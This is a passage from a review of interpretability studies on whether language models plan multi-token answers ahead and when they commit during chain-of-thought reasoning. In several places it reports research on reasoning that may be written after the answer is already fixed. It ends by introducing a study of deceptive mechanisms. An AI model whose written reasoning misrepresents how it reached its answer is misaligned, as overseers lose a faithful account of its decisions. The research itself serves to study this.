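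Yan and Jia confirmed with causal tracing that the earlier answers affect the next one. Adding noise to the earlier answers and then restoring the most important internal states changed the next answer's probability by about 0.55, roughly as much as in the same experiment on the subject. The earlier answers also helped the model recall new ones. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to them, the MLPs gave less support to the cities the model had not yet named.

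A one-answer test has no earlier answer to suppress, so only the promotion is visible. The list experiment also shows that a low final probability doesn't always mean the model lacks a fact. At the second step, "Beijing" scores low because the model has just output it.

The study still scored only the first token of each answer, such as "Shape" for the song "Shape of You". This causes a problem when two answers start with the same token. Llama's list of Meryl Streep films begins with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. When the model is about to name the second film, "The" is the first token of both that film and the one it should suppress, so both films get the same score. The model must avoid the repetition at the next token, which the study didn't score.

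Yan and Jia also kept only lists with three correct answers. This left about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors, so the results mostly describe subjects that the models know well.

### Tests on later tokens and whole names

Most localisation claims rest on the start of an answer:

| Claim | What the study scored | Evidence on longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's last token (Meng and colleagues) | Probability of the object token | None from tracing |
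| Attention extracts the answer after the relation arrives (Geva and colleagues) | The predicted token, sometimes only part of a name | First tokens only |
| Several sets of layers can retrieve the same fact (Hochman and colleagues) | One-token answers | None |
| The relation takes effect before the entity (Agarwal) | The first generated answer | No results by length |
| Models promote all answers, then suppress used ones (Yan and Jia) | The first token of each answer | First tokens only |
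| Later answer tokens need fewer layers (Gupta and colleagues) | Each token of answers up to three tokens long | Yes, but only with a lens |

Newer work has mostly extended causal tracing to other kinds of model, not to longer answers. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many MLPs, called experts. It traces part of the recall in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base to one expert in layer 44, but it uses only one-token CounterFact answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked positions instead of always predicting the next token. The paper gives the model a block of masks for the answer but scores only the first masked position.

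Earlier research found that a simple linear map can often turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for a related object, but it scored only the object's first token. Morand and colleagues tested this claim on whole names. They trained such a map on 50 landmarks and their countries, then had the model write out each country's full name for other landmarks. The name was exactly right in 74% of cases. This is good evidence that the earlier result was not just an effect of first-token scoring, at least for countries, which have fairly short names.

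Causal tracing could also score whole answers, but the choice of score matters. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome that averages the probabilities of several output tokens, although its example for factual knowledge uses only "Apple" as the continuation of "Steve Jobs was the founder of". With a longer answer, a plain average could hide a large change in the probability of the least likely token. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.99, the average is 0.545, but the probability of both together is only 0.099. An intervention that halved the first token's probability would halve the answer's probability but lower the average by less than a tenth. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this problem, and reporting each one separately would also show which part of the answer the intervention had changed.

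## Whether the whole answer is represented before its first token appears

When a model is about to write "New", it may already represent the whole answer, "New York". It may also represent only "New", in which case the next step determines whether "York" or "Jersey" follows. The first token's probability can be the same in both cases.

The whole-answer hypothesis is that the model's internal state contains the complete answer before the first token appears, and the later tokens express it. The stepwise hypothesis is that the state contains only a likely start to the answer, and the model works out each later token from the question and what it has already written. A transformer could work either way, because attention gives later positions access to the vectors computed at earlier ones.

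The hypotheses predict different results for answers that share a prefix. Suppose a researcher takes a question whose answer is New York and replaces the model's state just before the answer with the state from a question whose answer is New Jersey. The original question stays in the prompt, and the researcher supplies "New" as the first token. If the model relies on a complete answer stored in that state, it should continue with "Jersey". If it works out the answer one token at a time, it should write "York", because neither the question nor the first token has changed.

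Reading the state without changing it gives weaker evidence, because a powerful decoder might work out "York" by itself from a state that contains little more than the question. First-token cueing is also inconclusive. Models often completed an answer correctly from a token they wouldn't have chosen, which shows that they can work step by step, but they may work differently when they choose the first token themselves.

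### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens rank single tokens. If "black" comes first, the ranking doesn't show whether the model will produce "black hole" or "black coffee".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that looks further ahead. A small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer vectors at the same position and at every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is called the Jacobian. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

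$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

To read a vector $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The lens ranks the tokens that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. The ranking often includes words that the model uses to reach an answer but never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. The tuned lens is less useful for finding these intermediate words because it is trained to predict the final output, so it tends to show the answer and miss the steps before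 it.

However, the Jacobian lens still has only one direction per token. It shows "prompt injection" as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, groups the lens's output into key concepts and tokens the model is about to write. A list that contains "New", "York" and "Jersey" could mix the two kinds. The method also doesn't extend easily to phrases, because the probability of a second token depends on which token the model wrote first.

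### Vectors for whole words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the Template Lens, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. They averaged the internal vectors at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$ for each word $w$, and computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors normally vary, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The vector $t_w$ is the direction that best separates contexts leading up to $w$ from other contexts.

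In a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext", while the Template Lens showed "blackmail". The researchers also asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the Jacobian-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not. In a test with unspoken words of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words, while the Template Lens did about equally well at every length.

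This is evidence that models represent some multi-token names as units. It's less clear whether a template detects an intention to write the whole word, because passages that lead up to "photosynthesis" are mostly about plants, and the template may partly detect the subject. The lens is also unreliable just before a word appears. When the model's next word was in the template vocabulary, the lens ranked it among the top ten only 67% of the time.

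The other extension, the Oracle Lens, doesn't need a fixed list. One extra model learns to turn phrases into template-like vectors. Another learns to propose phrases whose vectors add up to as close a match to the internal state as possible. At "for k" in a piece of code, one proposed phrase continued the line for several tokens, up to the call that lists a dictionary's items. But on average the phrases explained only 31% of the variation in the (rescaled) internal states. The model that proposes phrases is also a trained language model, so it could have completed a familiar line of code even if the state didn't contain all of it.

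### Concept Lens

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, developed a cheaper method, which they call Concept Lens. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first identify the object as a black hole, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that phrase. The method first proposes phrases and then scores them:

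1. The Jacobian lens ranks the vocabulary for the internal state at one layer. In this example, "black" comes eighth.
2. The same model receives the original prompt again, with an instruction to name a concept that starts with "black". It completes the phrase in several ways. The researchers repeat this with other tokens from the ranking.
3. For each proposed phrase, the model reads a fixed text that tells it to remember the phrase and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The researchers take the internal vectors from the sentence about Paris and subtract the average vectors for that sentence. The remainder mostly reflects the remembered phrase.
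4. They compare this remainder with the original state and rank the phrases together with all single tokens.

They tested five models on 2,400 prompts of this kind, and counted a success if the right phrase reached the top ten at any layer in a broad middle range. They ran the method with the Jacobian lens and with R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. For comparison, they built a Template Lens with 38,400 entries. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with pairs of phrases that share a first token:

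| Model | Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens | Same-start pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 22 of 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 26 of 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 19 of 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 26 of 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 25 of 37 |
| Average | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% | |

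Much of the lead over the Template Lens comes from coverage. The Template Lens's list contained only 25.7% of the target phrases, so it couldn't have scored higher than that. When the researchers gave every method the right phrase as a candidate, the Template Lens placed it in the top ten for 68% to 81% of prompts, and Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens did so for 80% to 99%.

Because the model receives the prompt again when it proposes phrases, it could produce "black hole" from the description alone. For Qwen3.6-27B, proposals made without a first token from R-lens included the right phrase more often (61.7%) than proposals made with one (43.0%). But the scoring stage depends on the internal state. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and substituted the state from a prompt about another concept, the rate at which the right phrase ranked among the top ten candidates fell from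 61–88% to 1–11%.

The method's results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Qwen3-14B's top-ten rate with the Jacobian lens was at most 4% when the prompts ended by asking for only the answer. Gong and colleagues suggest that the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept with those prompts.

Gong and colleagues ran a control to test whether the vectors from the remembering step represent whole words. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". The vector built from the pieces was closest to the original word's Jacobian-lens direction in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. Averaging the directions of the two pieces produced this match in at most 66.8%. So these models combine tokens into a unit when they read a word, but the control doesn't test whether they form such a unit before they write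 a word.

Another result fits the stepwise hypothesis at least as well. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the whole phrase exactly in 89.9% of cases. A model that can predict "hole" this reliably once it has the prompt and "black" doesn't need to have represented "hole" in advance.

### Phrases with the same first token

The test closest to the problem of "black hole" and "black coffee" used 37 pairs of phrases that share a first token, so a method that used only that token would always score both phrases equally. Each pair had two prompts, one implying each phrase, and Concept Lens passed only if it preferred the right phrase for both. It passed on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. When the researchers assigned the phrase vectors to the wrong phrases, it passed on four to six pairs in the three smaller models.

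The state therefore contains information that separates many of these phrases before the model has written any part of them. That information may be about the prompt's subject rather than the phrase itself. A prompt about gravity differs from a prompt about drinks in many ways, any of which could favour "black hole". Adam Smith and Adam Levine would be easy to separate for the same reason. New York and New Jersey would make a harder test, because they are neighbouring American states.

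Gong and colleagues also intervened on the state, using pairs of prompts about the same property of different concepts. They removed one concept's vector and added the other's. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, the other prompt's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it. With random vectors of similar size, this happened in at most 1.6% of trials. The models evidently use these representations, although reaching the top ten is a weaker result than becoming the model's answer.

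In all of these experiments, the phrase is a step towards the answer. They show that a model can represent "black hole" internally without writing it, but not that it represents "event horizon" as a unit before writing the first token of that answer.

### How far ahead the state reaches

Other researchers have looked for the upcoming text itself. In Future Lens (2023), Pal and colleagues showed that a single internal vector contains information about tokens beyond the next one. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites this result as a reason to expect that an unmodified model can propose several tokens at once. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also observes that ordinary models contain a lot of information about later tokens, and trains them to use it better.

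A model sometimes needs information about a later word to get the next token right. In English, for example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the following word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied Future Lens at the position where a model chooses the article. In late layers, the five most likely guesses included the word after the article up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen tokens. Starting "New York" or "New Jersey" doesn't require the same look-ahead, because "New" is the correct start for both.

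In ordinary text, information about upcoming tokens fades quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear decoders to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily, and at eight tokens ahead the decoders did no better than guessing from word frequency. Typical answers to factual questions are shorter than eight tokens, so the later tokens of a name could still be represented before its first token appears.

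Over longer distances, a state may indicate what the text will be about without specifying the words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, took the internal state of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a paragraph break and tried to recover the next paragraph from it. In one method, they copied the state into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In another, they trained a linear map from the state to a numerical summary of the paragraph and turned the summary back into text. They measured how similar the result was to the real paragraph, with 1 as the maximum:

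| Text compared with the real next paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Written from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Written from the copied state | 0.43 |
| Written after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Decoded with the linear map | 0.55 |
| Written again with the full original text | 0.82 |

The state was therefore about as informative as five tokens of the real paragraph. But the linear map recovered mostly the general subject. Only 3% of its texts shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the copied state and 17% for the five tokens. The information also appeared late. In Gemma-2-9B, text generated from states before the paragraph break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next topic, rising to 0.48 at the break.

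Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the ability to decode upcoming content, and they acknowledge that a complex decoder might infer a plan the model doesn't have. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to reduce this risk. They compressed groups of internal vectors into a small set of codes, without training the compressor to predict any particular text. They then measured how much the code $Z_A$ for the states before the output reveals about the code $Z_B$ for later states:

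$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

This quantity, the mutual information, is zero if the two codes are unrelated. Its absolute size depends on the number of codes, so the researchers only compared values within the same experiment. When the text followed local grammatical rules, the states held information mostly about the next token. They held more information about later tokens in tasks that required looking further ahead.

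The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't write. This suggests a possibility between the two hypotheses, in which the state contains several possible answers and the model narrows them down as it writes. *Before the Choice* (2026) urges caution about such findings. A decoder may find an alternative in a state because the model computed it, because the state describes a situation that allows it, or because the decoder reconstructed it.

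### Planned rhymes

Rhyming couplets show most clearly that a model can contain information about a later word without using it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme for a second line at the line break, before writing the line. Ma and Rui looked for the same planning in open models and found that linear decoders could predict the rhyme word from the state at the line break. The decoders did better on larger models in all three families tested.

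They then replaced the state at the line break with one taken from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, but almost none did in any of the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line while writing, even though their state at the line break also contained it. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, but the difference from the other models is large.

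Gurnee and colleagues found a case where a planned word affected the wording before it. After "The soldier marched into the night", the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This is strong evidence that the model looked ahead in that example. But a rhyme restricts the end of a line in advance, and a factual question doesn't similarly restrict the last token of a name.

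### Heads that copy whole words

The most direct test of the two hypotheses concerns copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how models repeat a multi-token word from earlier in the prompt, such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Their prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by a name, then repeats the string and the name's first token. The model should continue with the name's second token.

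In a corrupted version, random tokens replace the first string and its name, which leaves the model nothing to copy. The researchers took the output of one attention head from the intact run, at the position just before the repeated name begins, and inserted it into the corrupted run. A head's score is the average increase in the probability of the name's second token, $c_2$:

$$\text{score} = P(c_2 \mid \text{with the inserted output}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{without it}).$$

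The first token is present in both runs, so any increase in the second token's probability must come from information that the head supplied before the name began. Some heads did cause an increase. When random token sequences replaced the names, the largest effects were at least three times smaller. Feucht and colleagues conclude that these heads, which they call concept induction heads, copy a word as a unit. The heads also tend to attend to the last token of the earlier word, where models usually gather information about the whole word.

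Other heads copy one token at a time. When Feucht and colleagues disabled these heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer repeat nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences that it would normally have copied exactly. Disabling the concept heads instead made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. They scored these tasks by the first token, so the experiment with the second token is better evidence that a head carries a whole word.

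This is good evidence for the whole-answer hypothesis in copying. In recall, the name isn't in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. The same design could work there with questions whose answers share a first token, such as Adam Smith and Adam Levine. If inserting the state from the Levine question into the Smith question made "Levine" more likely after "Adam", the state must have carried more than the first token. If it had no effect, the model might still have represented the whole name but worked out the surname again from the question.

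### When the model can't produce the name

If a model holds a whole name before writing it, some of that information might remain even when it fails to write the name. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested this on three small models, using descriptions of 200 everyday objects that didn't mention the object's name. For each object, he compared the model's internal state after the description with its states after the correct name and after ten other names of similar length and familiarity. The score would be 1 if the correct name always ranked first, and guessing would give 0.27. The best layers scored 0.76 in Qwen2-0.5B, 0.90 in SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.91 in Phi-3-mini.

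This similarity seems to reflect the object more than the spelling of its name. When Cárdenas Piepereit removed the directions associated with the name's tokens from the state, the scores barely changed. A method that has the model describe the state in words scored close to chance.

He also copied states into a prompt without a description and measured the probability of the full name. Copying only the last position's state halfway through the network had almost no effect. Three quarters of the way through, the state from the correct description made the name more probable than the state from a similar object's description did, by a factor of about 2 in the two smaller models and about 70 in Phi-3-mini. This probability covers all the name's tokens together, so the whole increase could have come from the first token.

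For 33 to 65 objects per model, the model failed to produce the name but picked the right description from four options. Cárdenas Piepereit matched some of these with similar objects that the model had named correctly, which gave 15 to 34 pairs per model. The similarity scores didn't differ significantly between failures and successes. But copying the states for the whole description raised the probability of the name about 5 to 12 times as much in the successes as in the failures. He describes the name information as "reduced but not absent" when naming fails.

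With so few pairs, a similar score doesn't prove that the information is equally strong in both groups. Copying the states for the whole description is nearly the same as giving the model the description again, so the result may show only that those states identify the object, without containing its name.

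## When the answer is settled during written reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can run to thousands of tokens. Its first token may be "First" or "Okay", from which a tester can learn nothing about the answer. The probabilities just before the final answer aren't much more useful, because by then the reasoning has usually made one answer nearly certain.

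*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, to answer a question. The right answer was Robin Tunney, and this was the most likely outcome until position 34 of the response, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. The model's confidence in its top answer was about 40% at the first token of the response and nearly 100% at the last.

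So the first token of a name still selected the answer, but that token appeared in the middle of the reasoning, which neither of the usual single-token tests measures.

### Scoring a verdict before the model writes it

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which a model's preference between two answers stops changing. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

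The model used greedy decoding, so letting it continue from an intermediate position would reveal nothing, since it would always write the same text again. Instead, the researchers added up the probabilities of complete "yes" phrases and complete "no" phrases at every position. If $S$ is the logarithm of an answer's total, the preference at position $t$ is

$$\delta_t = S(\text{yes}) - S(\text{no}).$$

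A value of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability that the two answers share. They then defined three quantities:

- **Answer onset** is the first token at which a program can read the verdict from the text.
- **Commitment time** is the earliest position before the onset at which $\delta_t$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that the favoured answer doesn't change again before the onset.
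- **Lead** is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset.

They also tried a reworded prompt, different verdict words, and a task in which the model had to say whether one sum was larger than another. Later they repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format:

| Task | Problems | Accuracy | Mean lead in tokens | Mean lead in the stricter repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
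| Even or odd | 96 | 100% | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 96 | 100% | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 100% | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 64 | 84% | 31.1 | 13.7 |

By definition, every run with a commitment time has a lead of at least one token, so only the size of the lead is informative. On the even-or-odd tasks, the lead isn't very impressive. A human reader can already tell the verdict from "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, but the program doesn't register it until "yes" or "no" appears. A lead of 3.5 tokens could be little more than the distance from "even" or "odd" to "yes" or "no". In the original run of the first task, the median lead was 10 tokens, so the preference may typically have settled only after the model had written the total.

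The comparison of sums is better evidence of early commitment. In the original run, the preference settled on average about five tokens into the response, before the model could have written out both sums. A model can often guess which of two sums is larger from the size of the numbers, but their size doesn't help it guess whether a sum is even.

The model can also commit early to a wrong answer. In the original run, it got ten comparisons wrong, and in eight of them its preference had settled on the wrong verdict before the onset, by an average of 18.6 tokens, compared with 32.9 for correct answers. $\delta_t$ therefore shows what the model is going to write, whether or not it's true.

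The commitment time is only known in hindsight. On the first even-or-odd task, the favoured verdict changed more than four times on average before the onset. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped as soon as $\delta_t$ was large and its sign had stayed the same for three positions. The verdict favoured at that point matched the final one only 52% of the time, close to chance. Rules tuned on other runs did much better.

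The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state while it runs). At the strongest setting, $\delta_t$ moved in the intended direction in 68% of cases. The average shift was only 0.12, while the typical margin between the verdicts was about 2.6. The favoured verdict changed in 1.6% of cases, and no final answer changed in a small test with generated text. The measurement predicts the answer, but these experiments don't show that the steered direction controls it.

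Each of these tasks has two possible verdicts, so one verdict is nearly always ahead of the other, even if the model has computed nothing yet. Zhang and colleagues leave questions with more than two possible answers to later work. For a question such as the one about the actress, a tester would first have to list the candidate names and the ways to write each one.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning begins

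Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the model had written any reasoning at all. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the internal state at the colon. They averaged these states over questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

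$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They then used the similarity between $w$ and the state for a new question to predict the model's final answer. For questions about anachronisms and about acceptable behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 in every model. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of sentences about sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning raised accuracy most.

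A probe can make these predictions even if the model hasn't stored an answer in any strong sense. One of the anachronism questions mentions an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, and a probe could predict "yes" from a state that represents only that mismatch. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as implausibility, and that no part of the state means "my answer is A".

To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added multiples of $w$ to the state at every token the model generated. This changed answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length orthogonal to $w$. This comparison matters because any large enough disturbance makes a model guess, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task changes about half the answers. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, they reported that steering changed the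 answer in more than half of cases, but in the later abstract they wrote only that it often did.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer words directly. But it clearly affected the reasoning too. One model had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi, but under steering it wrote that he is a basketball player and used this to justify the opposite answer. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct, but the model gave an answer that didn't follow from it.

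Two further tests changed the reasoning text. Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with similar reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed many more, including 52% to 78% on anachronisms, where the pre-reasoning probes were nearly perfect. These models had a strong initial preference that usually survived when nothing contradicted it, but they hadn't committed before they reasoned, if commitment means that the answer no longer changes.

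The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks.

### A short planning horizon

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much less foresight. The researchers trained a lens, called Tele-Lens, to predict the final answer from the model's state at each token of the reasoning. They used it on 12 tasks with two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained to reason about these tasks.

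One task, Parity, asks whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The models count through the sequence in writing. For the smaller model, the probability that the lens gave the correct answer was 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Models do little better than chance on Parity when they have to answer without reasoning, even though the whole sequence is in the prompt and they could in principle work out the answer before they start counting.

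On common-sense questions and on MMLU, the lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a rough "gist" because it was less accurate than the answers the models gave without reasoning. That lower accuracy is weak evidence that the models had no precise answer yet, since an imperfect lens would also score lower than the model. The researchers also tested skipping the reasoning whenever the lens was very confident at the start. Qwen3-32B then skipped it for 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy.

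The lens needs a fixed set of answers that single tokens can identify, 20 tokens in all, so the researchers turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. The study therefore doesn't test when a model settles on a longer name.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues don't read the model's internal state. They take a response and go through it one position at a time, replacing the token there with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%. From each alternative they let the model finish the response 30 times and record the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the overall outcome distribution at that position is

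$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}.$$

A forking token is one whose replacement leads to very different outcomes. In the actress example, continuing from "Robin" at position 34 led to completely different answers than continuing from "Mia". Some forking tokens look much less important. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

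The researchers used a statistical model to find sudden changes in $o_t$ over the course of a response. They found at least one in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 32% on questions that combine several facts, and about 30% on two sets of mathematics problems. They found none on a coin-flip task. Analysing each response took about a million generated tokens, so they used only about 30 questions per task, and they tested only GPT-3.5.

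This is direct evidence that the text a model has written can determine its answer. It also counts against the idea that reasoning merely explains an answer fixed in advance, at least for responses that contain a sudden change.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with steering in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct. In a problem about the sale price of a book, the model's likely answer shifted between "3% profit", which the dataset marks as correct, and "3% loss". Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at position 114, but almost never worked after that. Across positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would reach that answer without steering. This supports the view that the model committed at the forking token, although the detailed result comes from a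 single problem.

A probe on Llama's own internal state predicted the distribution of possible outcomes more accurately than a probe on the state of a different model that had read the same text. This suggests that Llama's state contains information about where its reasoning may lead beyond what the text conveys.

### Task difficulty

These studies probably disagree in part because they used different questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on a corrected version of MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. They predicted each model's final answer from its internal state, and also had another model try to infer the answer from the reasoning written so far.

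On MMLU, the internal state revealed the answer from early in the reasoning, well before the text did. On GPQA-Diamond, both methods started much closer to chance and improved gradually. Larger models also settled on an answer earlier. At the start of reasoning on MMLU, the probe for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model was near chance, while the probe for the full model was accurate. So the early prediction in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* and the late prediction on Parity may both be right, because a model can have an answer before it writes any reasoning if one pass through the network is enough to find it.

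When a model settles on its answer depends on more than the difficulty of the question. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. They kept only cases in which the model had not answered correctly without reasoning and had become much more confident with it. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model but after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model family than on the dataset.

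The text after that sentence had much less influence on the answer than the text before it. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers after the sentence, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of cases. It kept its answer in 61% of cases when they cut the reasoning off at that sentence and altered the numbers before it.

### What each method measures

A probe tests whether someone could read the answer from the model's state. A forced answer is what the model would write if it had to stop reasoning at that point, and resampling shows what it would answer if it continued normally. The three results can differ even for the same model on the same question.

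The coin-flip task and Parity illustrate the difference. Both require the model to track whether a count is even or odd. Bigelow and colleagues found no sudden changes on the coin-flip task, while Xu and colleagues couldn't read the answer to Parity from the model's state until the count was finished. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible even without that difference. If a model counts reliably, nearly all its continuations end in the same answer from the start, although its state doesn't yet contain that answer, just as someone starting a long division may be certain to get it right without yet knowing the result.

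A probe trained to predict the final answer may also succeed by detecting the next name in the text. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied models reasoning about puzzles with several named candidates. They trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict which candidate the text would name next. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, the next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe only 22.1%, close to chance. The final-answer probe became accurate only just before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens earlier to 86% one token earlier.

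For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, however, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. They can't say why, because the model, the task and the type of probe had all changed, but the result fits the early answers that others found on MMLU. The type of probe matters a lot by itself. Boppana and colleagues got nearly chance results from simple probes that use one token's state, but good results from probes that combine many positions.

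Forced answers have their own problems. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But the 32% figure includes tasks where the model only had to pick a tool, and its answer almost never changed on those. For mathematics problems, the researchers recorded only the most probable token of the forced answer, so they would miss a change from 12 to 17 if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

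Scalena and colleagues also measured confidence by the first token of the forced answer, but they discarded all cases where two different answers began with the same token. The average rate of such collisions was 9%, so the shared-prefix problem affects studies of reasoning too.

A probe can sometimes read the answer early in the reasoning, before the model gives a stable answer when forced to respond. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model was asked directly for its answer at intermediate points, its answers changed substantially and usually became reliably correct only near the end of the reasoning. The paper recommends comparing probe results with the answer the model prefers at each point, and checking whether that preference lasts.

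### Secretly choosing a number

All these studies risk inferring an earlier choice from a later answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) calls this error deferred commitment and illustrates it with a guessing game. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model says 7.

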